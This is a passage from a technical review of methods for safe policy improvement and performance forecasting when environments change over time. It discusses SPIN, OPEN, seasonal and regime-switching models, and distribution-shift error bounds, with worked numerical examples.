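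But performance may not change in a straight line even when the environment changes steadily. If the robot's chance of breaking down per step starts at 0 and rises by 0.0005 every episode, its performance over five episodes is 100, 90.6, 82.0, 74.1 and 66.9. A straight line fitted to these numbers predicts 49.7 for the seventh episode, but the true figure is 54.2. Chandak and colleagues mostly use sines and cosines, which fit more shapes, but a fixed number of them can't fit every trend.

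### How SPIN works

Chandak and colleagues base an algorithm called SPIN (Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary Settings) on the trend assumption. It starts from a trusted policy, such as the doctor's settings, and repeats the following steps.

SPIN runs the current policy for a few episodes and splits the new data into a training set and a test set. As in the method of Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, it uses the training set to find a promising policy and the test set only to test that policy.

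For each policy it considers, SPIN uses importance sampling to estimate how the policy would have scored in each past episode. Suppose the old policy gave the larger of two doses with probability 0.2, and the new one would give it with probability 0.6. Whenever the old policy gave the larger dose, SPIN multiplies the rewards that follow by 0.6/0.2 = 3. Whenever it gave the smaller dose, SPIN multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. SPIN doesn't apply a dose's factor to earlier rewards, because the dose couldn't have affected them.

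These estimates are right on average but can be very noisy because the factors multiply, reaching 27 after three larger doses in a row. The method also requires the old policy to give every action some minimum probability. A doctor who always gives the dose in the formula produces no evidence about other doses. SPIN's search gives a small bonus to policies that keep some randomness, so that their data will be useful later.

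**Fitting the trend.** SPIN fits the chosen curve to the re-weighted scores by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. It then extends the curve to the coming episodes. If a policy will run for several episodes before the next update, SPIN forecasts its average performance over all of them.

**Finding the margin of error.** SPIN has only one real sequence of episodes, so it creates artificial ones with the wild bootstrap. Suppose the five scores were 0.81, 0.76, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.71. The best straight line still runs from 0.80 down to 0.72, as before, and the scores differ from it by +0.01, −0.02, 0, +0.02 and −0.01. The wild bootstrap randomly keeps or flips the sign of each error, then adds the results back to the line. If it flips the second and fifth, the artificial scores are 0.81, 0.80, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.73, and the forecast for two episodes ahead is 0.692 instead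 of 0.68. Over all possible flips, the forecast ranges from 0.648 to 0.712.

Flipping signs keeps every error at its original date and size. This matters because re-weighting makes some episodes much noisier than others, and shuffling the scores would destroy the trend. In the safety test, SPIN makes 500 artificial histories and divides each forecast's deviation by its estimated standard error. The distribution of these ratios determines how wide the confidence interval must be.

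SPIN picks the candidate policy with the highest lower bound on future performance. It adopts this policy only if the policy's lower bound on the test set is above the trusted policy's upper bound. Otherwise it keeps the trusted policy and collects more data.

### Tests on recommendations and insulin

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on two simulated problems. In one, a system recommends products to a user whose interests follow a seasonal cycle. In the other, the insulin simulator, the patient's body oscillates between two known configurations. Non-linear equations turn those changes into glucose levels, so nobody knows the exact performance trend, and the trend assumption holds approximately at best. In both problems, the trusted policy was nearly the best policy for the first episode.

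They compared SPIN with the earlier method of Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, which uses the average of past episodes and so assumes that nothing changes. Both methods had a target error rate of 5%. The environment changed at speeds from 0 (stationary) to 3. The results are averaged over 1,000 combinations of algorithm settings rather than taken from the best one, because users can't be expected to find it.

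The table gives the results for recommendations, along with variants of SPIN that show what each part contributes. A violation means using a policy that is worse than the trusted one.

| Method | Training/test split | Improvement at speeds 0, 1, 2, 3 | Violations at speeds 0, 1, 2, 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 50/50 | 0.62, 0.28, 0.21, 0.18 | 0.0, 4.7, 6.4, 6.6 |
| SPIN, smaller test set | 75/25 | 0.56, 0.22, 0.17, 0.14 | 0.0, 3.6, 5.1, 5.4 |
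| SPIN, larger test set | 25/75 | 0.48, 0.29, 0.21, 0.19 | 0.0, 4.6, 6.5, 7.0 |
| SPIN, search by average forecast | 50/50 | 0.70, 0.28, 0.24, 0.19 | 0.2, 4.9, 6.3, 7.1 |
| Trend but no safety test | 100/0 | 0.73, 0.22, 0.16, 0.19 | 9.4, 37.6, 40.2, 38.6 |
| Safety test but no trend | 50/50 | 0.85, 0.12, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.0, 19.8, 15.3, 11.9 |

When nothing changed, the method without a trend was safe and improved more than SPIN. Once the environment changed, it broke the guarantee two to four times as often as the target allowed and improved less than SPIN. SPIN broke the guarantee much less often. At speeds 2 and 3 its violation rate was above 5%, which Chandak and colleagues fairly describe as near the target, although a 5% guarantee should allow no more than that.

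The variants show that both parts are necessary. Without the safety test, forecasting the trend led to a worse policy almost 40% of the time. How SPIN searched for candidates made little difference, because the test rejected most of the bad ones. A smaller test set reduced the improvement, but it also brought violations closer to the target because wider margins of error made it harder for any candidate to pass.

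In the insulin simulations, the two methods improved the treatment by similar amounts, but only SPIN kept its violations near 5%. This is encouraging because the trend assumption wasn't exactly true there. But the simulated patient's body changed in a regular cycle, which sines and cosines fit well, and a real patient's changes may be less regular.

### Why slow change was more dangerous

The method that assumed no change did worst at speed 1, the slowest drift in the experiment, because faster drift often made its estimates too uncertain for it to replace the trusted policy.

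Suppose a new policy scored 0.05 better than the doctor's settings on average over the record, but is now slightly worse. Under slow drift, the margin of error for this difference might be 0.03, so the method usually adopts the new policy. Under fast drift, the margin might be 0.10, so the method usually keeps the doctor's settings. The 0.05 advantage is equally misleading in both cases, but the data look unreliable only under fast drift.

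This contradicts the common belief that assuming stationarity does little harm when change is slow. But the experiment measured how often the method chose a worse policy, not how much worse those policies were, so slow drift didn't necessarily do more total harm. Drift much slower than speed 1 may also cause few violations, since there were none at speed 0.

SPIN showed the opposite pattern, with more violations at higher speeds. It fitted curves with only two to five terms, chosen at random for each run, so it often couldn't match the true trend exactly. Faster change may have made this mismatch worse, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

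### What SPIN can't guarantee

SPIN's theory doesn't cover sudden jumps, such as damage to a robot or an upgrade of its sensors. A trend fitted to past scores won't predict the jump, and it can also give bad forecasts afterwards. Suppose a policy scores 0.50 three times, and then an upgrade permanently raises its score to 0.80. After two episodes at the new level, the best-fitting straight line rises by 0.09 per episode and predicts a score of 0.98 two episodes later. The clinic might therefore choose this policy over one that reliably scores 0.90.

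Chandak and colleagues prove that the confidence intervals reach their intended coverage as the number of episodes approaches infinity. The proof assumes a basis of sines and cosines, independent episodes and a trend of the assumed form. For any finite number of episodes, the coverage is approximate, and the theorem doesn't give the size of the error. The five scores that lay exactly on a line show the danger of small samples. Their errors around the fitted line are all zero, so flipping the signs changes nothing and the interval has no width.

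The theorem also requires one pattern, such as a cycle that repeats forever, to hold over the whole history, because the number of terms in the curve stays fixed while the record grows. This rules out a trend that keeps changing form. Chandak and colleagues suggest using forecasting models that adapt to local patterns, and checking the fit of the curve before relying on it.

SPIN also reuses its test data. Each safety test should use data that no earlier test has used, but this would leave very little data for each one. SPIN therefore adds new test data to the old, so the tests aren't independent, and the theorem doesn't account for this. The experiments suggest that the resulting error is small compared with the error from ignoring change. Even with fresh data, the 5% applies to each test separately. If 20 independent tests each had a 5% chance of approving a worse policy, the chance of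 at least one such mistake would be 64%.

SPIN also needs the exact probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions, because estimating them afterwards can bias the results. It also requires that the agent's actions don't affect how the environment changes, so it can't handle a robot whose motors wear out with use.

### Trends and seasons

In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) question whether a fitted trend predicts well enough even without jumps. They object that the forecasting method SPIN builds on splits the record into many periods, which leaves little data in each, and that a period's number is a poor predictor of what comes next. Their method uses features of time that recur, such as weekdays or seasons. To predict performance next January, it gives weight to data from last January and uses a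 separate model for whatever the season doesn't explain.

In a simulation, they used one year of data to predict a policy's performance in each of eight seasons of the next year. The trend method was far off in some seasons, especially the first two, while their method followed the changes closely. When the seasons had little influence on rewards, all the methods predicted about equally well.

Shimizu and colleagues also used two months of records from the video app Kuaishou, learning from the first month and testing on the second. The score was the fraction of a video's length that users watched, which can exceed 1 if they replay it. Policies from the trend method averaged 1.39, and those from the seasonal method averaged 1.60 to 1.67. A simpler method that ignored change scored 1.48, so fitting a trend didn't help here. But scores varied a lot between runs (standard deviations were 0.31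 to 0.70), so the ranking is uncertain. They measure accuracy and average reward, and don't offer a safety guarantee for the policies.

### Forecasting hazards

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) forecasts the conditions that make a policy's actions dangerous, rather than the policy's overall score. In a driving simulator, conditions such as traffic density and the aggressiveness of other drivers stay fixed within an episode but can change between episodes. The system infers the current conditions from the first few moments of driving and forecasts those of later episodes. It uses conformal calibration, which sets a margin based on past forecast errors, to estimate how far the real conditions might differ from the forecast.

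The system then makes a cautious prediction of the clearance, which is the distance to the nearest car minus the safe distance for the current speed. Before each action, it simulates several ways of steering and braking and rejects any whose predicted clearance is too small under any of the plausible conditions. If it rejects them all, it takes a cautious action such as braking.

Tomashevskiy tested this with two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, on a road where vehicles merge. Without the safety system, DQN's collision rate was 5.6% when conditions never changed and 19.1% when they had a 50% chance of changing after each episode. With the system, the rates were 0.2% and 0.95%. PPO's results were similar. On three other road layouts, the system reduced collisions by at least 92%.

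A comparison at a 30% chance of change shows how much of this came from forecasting.

| Version | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| No safety system | 17.52% |
| Fixed safety rule | 6.72% |
| Rule based on current conditions | 2.74% |
| Rule with forecasts, uncalibrated | 2.03% |
| Full system | 0.21% |

Adding forecasts to a rule that already used the current conditions lowered the collision rate by less than one percentage point. A fixed rule and knowledge of the current conditions lowered it much more. Calibrating the forecasts to allow for their errors then removed about nine-tenths of the remaining collisions, so calibration helped more than the forecasts themselves.

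The accompanying theorem gives a probability of at least 1 − α − nq that the car keeps its safety margin for the next n steps. Here α is the chance that the real conditions fall outside the calibrated range, and q is the chance at each step that the clearance is smaller than the cautious prediction. With α = 0.05, q = 0.01 and n = 10, the probability is at least 85%. Adding up the risks of ten such blocks to cover 100 steps gives a failure probability of at most 150%, which guarantees nothing.

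The theorem also assumes that α and q are correct for the conditions the car will meet. Tomashevskiy sets them from earlier episodes and assumes that conditions follow a pattern that can be learned from the past. This was true in the simulator because the chance of a change stayed the same throughout each test. On a real road, a new kind of traffic could make both error rates wrong before the system had any data about it.

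## Which other patterns of change are enough?

SPIN's trend assumption fixes the shape of the performance curve in advance. But change can be large, fast and irregular in shape and still be predictable, as long as something else about it stays the same. Suppose a patient's score alternates daily between 0.9 and 0.4. A speed limit loose enough to allow this gives almost no information about tomorrow's score. But anyone who knows that the alternation will continue can predict the score exactly, even a year ahead.

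In this example, the rule relating each day's score to the next stays fixed. Prediction is also possible if past conditions return, or if only one part of the data's distribution changes.

### A fixed rule of change

The robot in the earlier example earns 8 by walking and 10 by running, but each run wears the motors and lowers all later earnings by 5%. In this version, it has chosen at random each day, running with probability 0.2, and its owner is considering a new policy of running with probability 0.8. With fresh motors, the new policy would earn 9.6 a day on average and the old one 8.4.

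The owner can't just extend the past trend, because the old policy caused it. Earnings fall by an average of 1% a day under the old policy and would fall by 4% under the new one. After 20 days on the old policy, the new policy would earn about 7.9 a day. If the robot then switches to the new policy, an analyst who assumes the 1% decline will continue would predict 6.4 a day after 20 more days, but the true figure would be 3.5.

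Chandak and colleagues designed a method called OPEN for this problem. They assume that for any policy π whose performance we want to predict, and any policy π′ that actually runs in episode i,

Pr( ρ(π, i + 1) = y | environment i, π′ ) = Pr( ρ(π, i + 1) = y | ρ(π, i), π′ )

and that the right-hand side is the same for every episode. So the performance of π today, together with the policy that runs today, determines the probabilities for its performance tomorrow. For the robot, the expected performance tomorrow is today's performance times 1 − 0.05q, where q is today's probability of running. The assumption allows sudden jumps. But a collapse like patient B's can be no more likely on day 1,001 than on any earlier day with the same score and the same policy.

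### Re-weighting twice

Like SPIN, OPEN uses importance sampling to estimate how the new policy would have done on each past day. It multiplies the day's reward by a weight, which is 0.8/0.2 = 4 if the robot ran and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 if it walked. This corrects for that day's action, but the condition of the motors still depends on what the robot did the day before, so OPEN also multiplies by the previous day's weight. The table shows the possibilities for the first two days.

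| Day 1 | Day 2 | Probability | Combined weight | Reward on day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| run | run | 0.04 | 16 | 9.5 |
| run | walk | 0.16 | 1 | 7.6 |
| walk | run | 0.16 | 1 | 10 |
| walk | walk | 0.64 | 1/16 | 8 |

Multiplying the last three columns and adding up the rows gives 9.216. This is 9.6 × 0.96, exactly what the new policy would earn on day 2 if it had also run on day 1. Using only the weight for day 2 would give 9.504, which includes just 1% wear.

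As with SPIN, the old policy must sometimes take the actions that the new one favours. If the robot keeps its old policy, all the weights are 1, and the owner doesn't need to know what causes the decline.

OPEN then fits a line that predicts tomorrow's performance from today's. But today's performance is only an estimate. With fresh motors, the estimate is 40 if the robot ran and 2 if it walked, while the true value is 9.6. This noise in the input biases the slope. Even with data from a huge number of such robots, a simple regression through the origin would give a slope of about 0.915, a loss of 8.5% a day instead of 4%.

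To avoid this, OPEN first predicts today's estimate from yesterday's and uses the prediction as the input. Yesterday's estimate is correlated with the condition of the motors but not with the random error in today's estimate. Statisticians call such a quantity an instrumental variable. Chandak and colleagues prove that the slope then converges to the true value as the record grows, if the relationship is linear.

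The experiments tested OPEN on the robot, the insulin simulator, a car climbing a steep hill and a fleet of air ambulances. The car's engine lost power in proportion to the car's average speed. Four ambulances served 34 zones. Outside events changed the number of urgent calls, and frequent use made each ambulance slower. In each trial, OPEN used 2,000 episodes under one policy to predict the results of another policy over the next 200. There were 30 trials for each speed of change.

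A method that ignored change became more biased as the environments changed faster. The trend-fitting method that SPIN builds on did better, and OPEN did better still. In one run with the robot, OPEN correctly predicted that earnings would fall faster after the switch than they ever had in the record. It even beat the trend-fitting method in the insulin simulation, where doses didn't affect how the body changed. But the method that ignored change was the most accurate when nothing changed, and under fast change OPEN's estimates sometimes varied so much that its squared error was high.

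### What past scores can't reveal

Today's score alone may not be enough to predict tomorrow's. If performance follows a wave, a middling score could be rising or falling, and adding yesterday's score shows which. For a smooth wave that repeats every six days, tomorrow's distance from the average equals today's distance minus yesterday's. OPEN can use many past scores and used 400 in the experiments, but the proof covers only one.

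Chandak and colleagues say their assumption fails for a motor that wears out without any visible effect until it breaks. More performance scores don't help predict the breakdown. An engineer who could measure the wear directly might predict it, but OPEN uses only the scores.

The rule must also hold for conditions outside the record. In the example with the new policy, the owner has data on motors that have lost up to 18% of their earning power, but the forecast is for motors that have lost 64%. If worn motors deteriorate faster than new ones, the robot will earn less than predicted.

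Finally, OPEN produces a single number, without a confidence interval. Chandak and colleagues write that using it in its current form in safety-critical settings "would be irresponsible". The fixed rule makes prediction possible here, but nobody has yet turned that prediction into the kind of guarantee SPIN is meant to provide.

### Wear or rust?

Suppose the robot's motors also rust, and its earnings have fallen by 2% a day while it ran on a fifth of days. If rust caused the whole decline, earnings would also fall by 2% a day under the new policy, to 67% of their initial level after 20 days. If running caused it, each run reduces earnings by 10%, so under the new policy they would fall by 8% a day, to only 19% after 20 days.

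Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, measures both causes on the same scale. Let dₜ be how far the data's distribution would move at step t if the system did nothing, and κₜ the additional movement that its action causes. The unit is the Fisher–Rao distance, which counts a change as larger the more easily data would reveal it. Adding up the movements gives a drift budget:

C = Σₜ (dₜ + ακₜ)

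Here α is a constant that makes the two parts comparable, not an error rate. Zaichyk compares a system's average recorded loss with the average loss it would have had if each prediction had faced the next step's distribution. If the environment responds smoothly to the system's actions, the expected gap over T steps is at most of the order of

1/√T + C/T

With all constants set to 1 and 10,000 steps, the sampling error in the first term is 0.01. A drift budget C of 50 adds 0.005, and a budget of 500 adds 0.05. Collecting more data reduces only the first term, because the second, C/T, is the average drift per step. Zaichyk proves that in some environments the gap is as large as this formula allows, up to a constant. But the result is an average over one-step forecasts, so it can't guarantee anything about a particular day or a distant one.

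Zaichyk also shows that drift of this size can go undetected in a record of performance. In the proof, the environment repeatedly takes a small step up or down and then returns. A hundred steps of 0.01 add up to a distance of 1. The evidence about each step's direction is proportional to the square of the step's size, so the total is only about 0.01, too little to tell which way the environment moved.

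The robot's owner is better off, because the record includes the robot's actions. Rust lowers earnings every day, whereas wear lowers them only after days when the robot ran. OPEN's second weight uses this difference.

### Seasons that return

If each January resembles the last, data from last January are useful however much conditions changed in between. The seasonal method from Shimizu and colleagues relies on this. It divides the expected reward into two parts:

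expected reward = g(situation, season, action) + h(situation, time, action)

The function g is the same every time the season returns. The remainder h can change in any way, so the equation alone requires no assumption. The analyst makes an assumption by supposing that h matters little or that a model can predict how h will change.

Suppose a policy scored 0.80 last January, and a model fitted to the whole record predicts that the remainder h will be 0.05 lower this January, so the forecast is 0.75. If h falls by 0.12, the true score is 0.68 and the forecast is 0.07 too high. Shimizu and colleagues prove that the method's bias is always the part of the change in h that the model misses.

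The data must include the season being forecast, so data from January to June are no use for a forecast about December. Dividing the year into shorter periods reduces the bias, because conditions vary less within each period, but it also makes estimates noisier, because each period has fewer records. With 1,000 records, eight seasons have an average of 125 records each, while individual dates have fewer than three. In a simulation with eight true seasons, the bias shrank as the analyst divided the year into more seasons, until there were eight.

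Shimizu and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to use the older methods when conditions change, because the method did no worse than the others even when seasons hardly mattered. That seems too strong, since their simulated seasons had the same effect every year by design. In practice, an epidemic or a new competitor could make last January's data misleading about this January.

### Calm and crisis

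Other conditions return at irregular times. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, considers an environment that switches between a calm regime and a crisis regime. The distribution of the data within each regime is fixed, and so are the daily chances of entering and leaving a crisis. If a model's error rate is R₀ on calm days and R₁ on crisis days, then

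future error − past error = (future crisis share − past crisis share) × (R₁ − R₀)

For example, suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time on calm days and 40% on crisis days. If 5% of past days were crisis days, its error rate was 11.5%. If that share rises to 30%, the error rate rises by 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 percentage points, to 19%.

If the probabilities of switching between regimes are fixed, forecasts remain useful however far ahead they are made. Suppose today is calm, and the daily chance is 1% of entering a crisis and 5% of leaving one. The model's expected error rate is 10.3% tomorrow and 12.3% in ten days, then levels off at 15%. Under a speed limit on change, the bound keeps getting worse until it is vacuous. But the 15% is an average over both regimes, and the error rate on a crisis day is 40%.

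Learning the switching probabilities takes a long time. With these figures, a crisis begins about once every 120 days, and neighbouring days usually belong to the same regime. By Poudel's formula, 2,000 trading days (about eight years) count as only 12 independent observations.

Poudel tested the theory on ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025, using models that predicted whether an index would rise or fall the next day. Each model was trained on eight years of data and tested on the following two. A formula that used the actual share of crisis days in those two years had a correlation of 0.729 with the size of the change in error. This is weak support for the theory, because the formula and the measured change both contain the difference between the past and future crisis shares.

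When the formula used training data alone, the correlation was only 0.084, indistinguishable from zero. A classifier could tell calm days from crisis days with about 96% accuracy, but this didn't help to predict how much of the next two years would be spent in crisis. The test may exaggerate the difficulty, though, because it used the chance of entering a crisis the next day instead of a two-year forecast.

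### A regime that has never occurred

If the record contains only calm days, the two-patient argument applies to the crisis. Two possible crises could both fit the record but have opposite right answers to every yes-or-no question, so any model will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Poudel proves that the resulting loss is proportional to the chance of a crisis and doesn't shrink with more calm data. The unavoidable loss shrinks as the record gains crisis days.

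A clinic can still obtain a guarantee for the near future if it assumes that the chance of a crisis is the same every day. After 1,000 days without one, it can be 95% confident that the chance is below 0.3% a day. If so, an expected score of 0.80 on calm days implies an expected score of at least 0.797 tomorrow, even if the patient would score 0 in a crisis. The guarantee is much weaker over a longer period, because a daily chance of 0.3% would make at least one crisis in the next 1,000 days about 95% likely. The assumption is false for patient B, who collapses on a fixed date after 1,000 good days.

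### Covariate shift and label shift

An analyst can sometimes assume that only one part of the data's distribution changes. For example, a classifier might predict a label y (whether a patient is ill) from an input x (whether a blood marker is present). Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x | y), stays the same.

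Suppose 90% of ill patients have the marker, 30% of healthy patients have it, and half of all patients are ill. The classifier predicts illness whenever the marker is present. It misses 10% of the ill and wrongly flags 30% of the healthy, so its error rate is 20%. Overall, 60% of patients have the marker.

The classifier then moves to a new hospital, where 84% of patients have the marker. Nobody there has confirmed any diagnoses yet.

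| | Old hospital | New, covariate shift | New, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the marker | 60% | 84% | 84% |
| Patients who are ill | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| Ill among those with the marker | 75% | 75% | 96% |
| Ill among those without it | 12.5% | 12.5% | 56% |
| Classifier's error rate | 20% | 23% | 12% |

Under either assumption, the analyst can calculate the new error rate by re-weighting the old patients. The classifier's errors at the old hospital were the 15% of patients who were healthy with the marker and the 5% who were ill without it. Under covariate shift, each patient's weight is the new frequency of their input divided by the old frequency, which is 84/60 = 1.4 with the marker and 16/40 = 0.4 without it. The error rate is 0.15 × 1.4 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.23. Under label shift, 90% of patients must be ill to produce the new marker frequency, so the weights are 90/50 =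 1.8 for the ill and 10/50 = 0.2 for the healthy. The error rate is 0.05 × 1.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.12.

The inputs at the new hospital are identical in both cases, so even unlimited data on markers wouldn't reveal which error rate is correct. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* proves this with a similar example that uses two overlapping bell curves. More generally, it shows that one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the assumptions, the old data and the new inputs together leave only one possible p(y | x).

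Knowing p(y | x) is enough to work out the best classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best predictor. At the new hospital, the best rule under covariate shift is still to predict illness only for patients with the marker. Under label shift, most patients without the marker are also ill, so predicting illness for everyone lowers the error rate to 10%.

A few diagnoses would help a great deal to distinguish covariate shift from label shift. Among 20 patients without the marker, we would expect two or three to be ill under covariate shift and 11 under label shift. Both assumptions could also be wrong. Covariate shift fails if the marker becomes a less reliable sign of illness, for instance because a new drug triggers it. The usual calculation for covariate shift also requires that every kind of input in the new data occurred in the old data. Label shift fails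 if the disease changes so that fewer ill patients have the marker.

Both calculations also need inputs from the new hospital, so a forecast about next year would require a further assumption about how the inputs change.

### Features that keep their meaning

The old and new inputs can even be completely different on the surface. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) assumes that there is some way of describing the inputs that makes old and new examples look alike and relate to the labels in the same way. The analyst has a list of candidate descriptions but doesn't know which is right.

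Suppose we are choosing whether to diagnose lung scans by the texture of the lung or the brightness of the image. If brightness doesn't predict illness at the old hospital, we can rule it out with the old data alone. If both predict illness there, but the new hospital's scans have a brightness never seen before, we can rule out brightness with unlabelled scans from the new hospital. If the new scans have familiar textures and brightnesses in new combinations, the two features give conflicting diagnoses, and only labelled scans can show which is right.

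Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that their methods reach the best possible accuracy in the first two situations as the amount of data grows. The total variation distance between old and new scans may be 1 throughout, so a guarantee based only on that distance would be vacuous. However, their result holds only if the list contains a suitable description.

### Looking for the worst plausible labels

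In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) bound a classifier's error on new data without requiring the analyst to choose between covariate shift and label shift. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original classifier on old data and disagree with it on new data. The critic's predictions represent a possible set of true labels under which the original classifier would do much worse than before.

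The disagreement discrepancy is the rate at which the two classifiers disagree on new data minus the rate on old data. With n labelled old examples and m unlabelled new ones, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

new error ≤ old error + discrepancy + √( (n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm) )

With 10,000 examples of each kind and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.027. The bound assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the classifier's discrepancy with the true labels, meaning that the real change is no worse for the classifier than the worst change a simple critic can find.

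With the blood marker as the only input, there are four possible critics: follow the marker, do the opposite, call everyone ill, or call everyone healthy. The last has the largest discrepancy. It disagrees with the classifier about every patient with the marker, which is 60% of patients at the old hospital and 84% at the new one. Ignoring sampling error, the new error rate is therefore at most 20% + 24% = 44%. This bound is loose, but it holds under both covariate shift, where the error rate is 23%, and label shift, where it is 12%. If the marker came to indicate health instead of illness, the error rate could exceed 44%, and the assumption would be false.

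Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on image classifiers, using critics that were linear functions of the features the classifiers had learned. They report that the bound held "effectively 100%" of the time and remained informative even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%. Methods that estimate accuracy directly from unlabelled data were accurate on average, but they usually overestimated it, especially when the true accuracy was low. The bound failed only a few times, all with one type of learned features, for a reason Rosenfeld and Garg had expected.

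They also point out that their assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error. The assumption is easier to think about than the bound, but no safer. If the true labels at a new hospital follow a pattern too complex for any simple critic, the classifier may do worse than the bound allows, and the unlabelled data might not show it.

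## Can past data show that the assumption holds?

The guarantees in the last three sections all required the clinic to assume something about change, such as a drift rate, the shape of a trend or a rule that stays fixed. The 1,000 days of data can partly replace such an assumption. An algorithm that isn't given the environment's rate of change can learn almost as well as one that is. But a safety guarantee requires knowing how well the algorithm has learned, which is harder.

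### Choosing a window without knowing the drift

The best number of past days to average depends on the drift rate, which the clinic usually doesn't know. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm chooses the number from the data alone. It starts with a window containing only the latest day. At each window size r, it compares the average over the last r days with the average over the last 2r. If the two averages differ by at most four times the sampling error, it doubles the window. Otherwise it stops and uses r days.

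Suppose a patient's performance was 0.80 for years and dropped to 0.30 512 days ago. If the sampling error is 1/√r, the averages over 512 days or fewer are all close to 0.30, so the algorithm keeps doubling r until it reaches 512. It then compares the average over the last 512 days, about 0.30, with the average over the last 1,024 days, about 0.55. The difference of 0.25 is more than the permitted 0.18, so the algorithm stops and correctly estimates today's performance as about 0.30. To evaluate many policies or prediction rules, the algorithm compares the averages for each one and uses the largest difference.

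Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is, with high probability, within a constant factor of the best error bound for any window. The constant in their proof is above 20, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the error scales than for calculating it. If nothing has changed, the algorithm does almost as well as one that assumes no change and uses the whole record.

The adaptive algorithm can do better than a method that is given the drift rate. Suppose the distribution moves by Δ = 0.001 every day, but only back and forth, so it's never further than 0.001 from today's distribution. With all constants set to 1, a method given only Δ would use about 100 days of data and have an error of about 0.1. The adaptive algorithm can use the whole record, and its error approaches 0.001 as the record grows.

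### An error bound with an unknown term

The clinic can calculate the sampling error for any window, but not the drift error, because that depends on how far today's distribution is from the earlier ones, and the clinic has only one observation from today. Mazzetto (2024) makes this point in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*. The paper's algorithm estimates only the sampling error from the data. That estimate is useful when, for example, an online shop keeps changing its products and nobody knows how many different ones customers might buy.

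Suppose a patient scores either 0 or 1 each day, and the expected score was 0.80 until yesterday but fell to 0 this morning. Today's score is 0, but an unchanged patient would also score 0 on one day in five. The averages over the last 512 and 1,024 days are almost equal, so the algorithm keeps doubling its window and estimates today's expected score as about 0.80. This error doesn't contradict the theorem, because even a one-day window has an error bound of about 1. The algorithm is nearly as good as the best window, but nobody can tell from the data that the best window is useless today.

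More observations per day would help. Mazzetto and Upfal mention earlier methods that estimate the drift when there are several samples from each distribution. A hospital that treats hundreds of similar patients a day could measure how much conditions changed between last month and today, but it would still have no samples from next month.

### Why confidence intervals can't adapt

Statisticians found the same gap between learning and knowing when they estimated curves from noisy points. The smoother the curve, the more neighbouring points one can average. *Adaptive confidence intervals for regression functions under shape constraints* (2013) gives the length of the best confidence interval for one point on the curve when the smoothness is known. It is of the order of

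M^(1/(1+2β)) × n^(−β/(1+2β))

Here n is the number of observations, β measures the smoothness and M limits how fast the curve can vary. If β = 1, the slope is at most M, so the curve changes by at most M/n between neighbouring observations. The formula then becomes (M/n)^(1/3), the cube root of the drift rate, as in the earlier bounds. With M = 1 and a million observations, the formula gives 0.01. If the slope also changes only gradually (β = 2), it gives 0.004.

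For the usual kinds of smoothness, an analyst who doesn't know β can't construct an interval that is short when the curve is smooth, long when it is rough, and reliable in both cases. Low (1997) proved in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals* that if an interval has to be reliable for the rougher curves, its length can't shrink at the faster rate when the true curve is smooth. Cai and Low (2004) worked out how short such intervals can be, up to a constant factor, in *An Adaptation Theory for Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*.

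Patient C from the earlier example shows why. C's performance has always been 0.50. Patient E's performance was also 0.50 until 300 days ago, but has since fallen by 0.0001 a day to 0.47. If each score is 0 or 1, the total variation distance between their records is about 0.24. A 95% interval must contain 0.47 at least 95% of the time for patient E, so it must contain 0.47 at least 71% of the time for patient C. For C it must also contain 0.50 at least 95% of the time, so at least 66% of the time it contains both numbers and is at least 0.03 wide.

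This holds no matter how long the record is, even though C has never changed. If the clinic could assume that nothing changes, a million days of data would give an interval only about 0.002 wide. To be safe for patient E, the clinic has to give up most of that precision for patient C.

The review *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation* (2012) explains that estimators can often adapt to unknown smoothness with little or no loss of accuracy, but that adaptation is "essentially impossible" for confidence intervals in many common cases. An interval put around an adaptive estimate generally either misses the truth too often or is longer than necessary. Genovese and Wasserman describe the result as "knowing that we are close to the true function" without being able to demonstrate it.

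Robins and van der Vaart (2006), in *Adaptive Nonparametric Confidence Sets*, construct regions for a whole curve, and the size of these regions does adapt, but only to a limited extent. Low's theorem also allows adaptation when the analyst knows something about the curve's shape. For example, suppose a patient is recovering from an illness and performance can only rise. Today's performance is then at least the average of the past 1,000 days, so the clinic's old lower bound of 0.76 is valid today and on every later day, however fast performance rises. But this relies on the patient never relapsing, which the scores can't show.

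### When is learning possible at all?

A much weaker assumption to test is that the data make learning possible at all. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (Hanneke, 2017) studies this for a learner that must predict the answer for each input. A fixed but unknown rule determines the answers, while the inputs may arrive in any way. The learner sees the first n inputs with their answers. It succeeds if, for every possible rule, its long-run average error on later inputs approaches zero as n grows.

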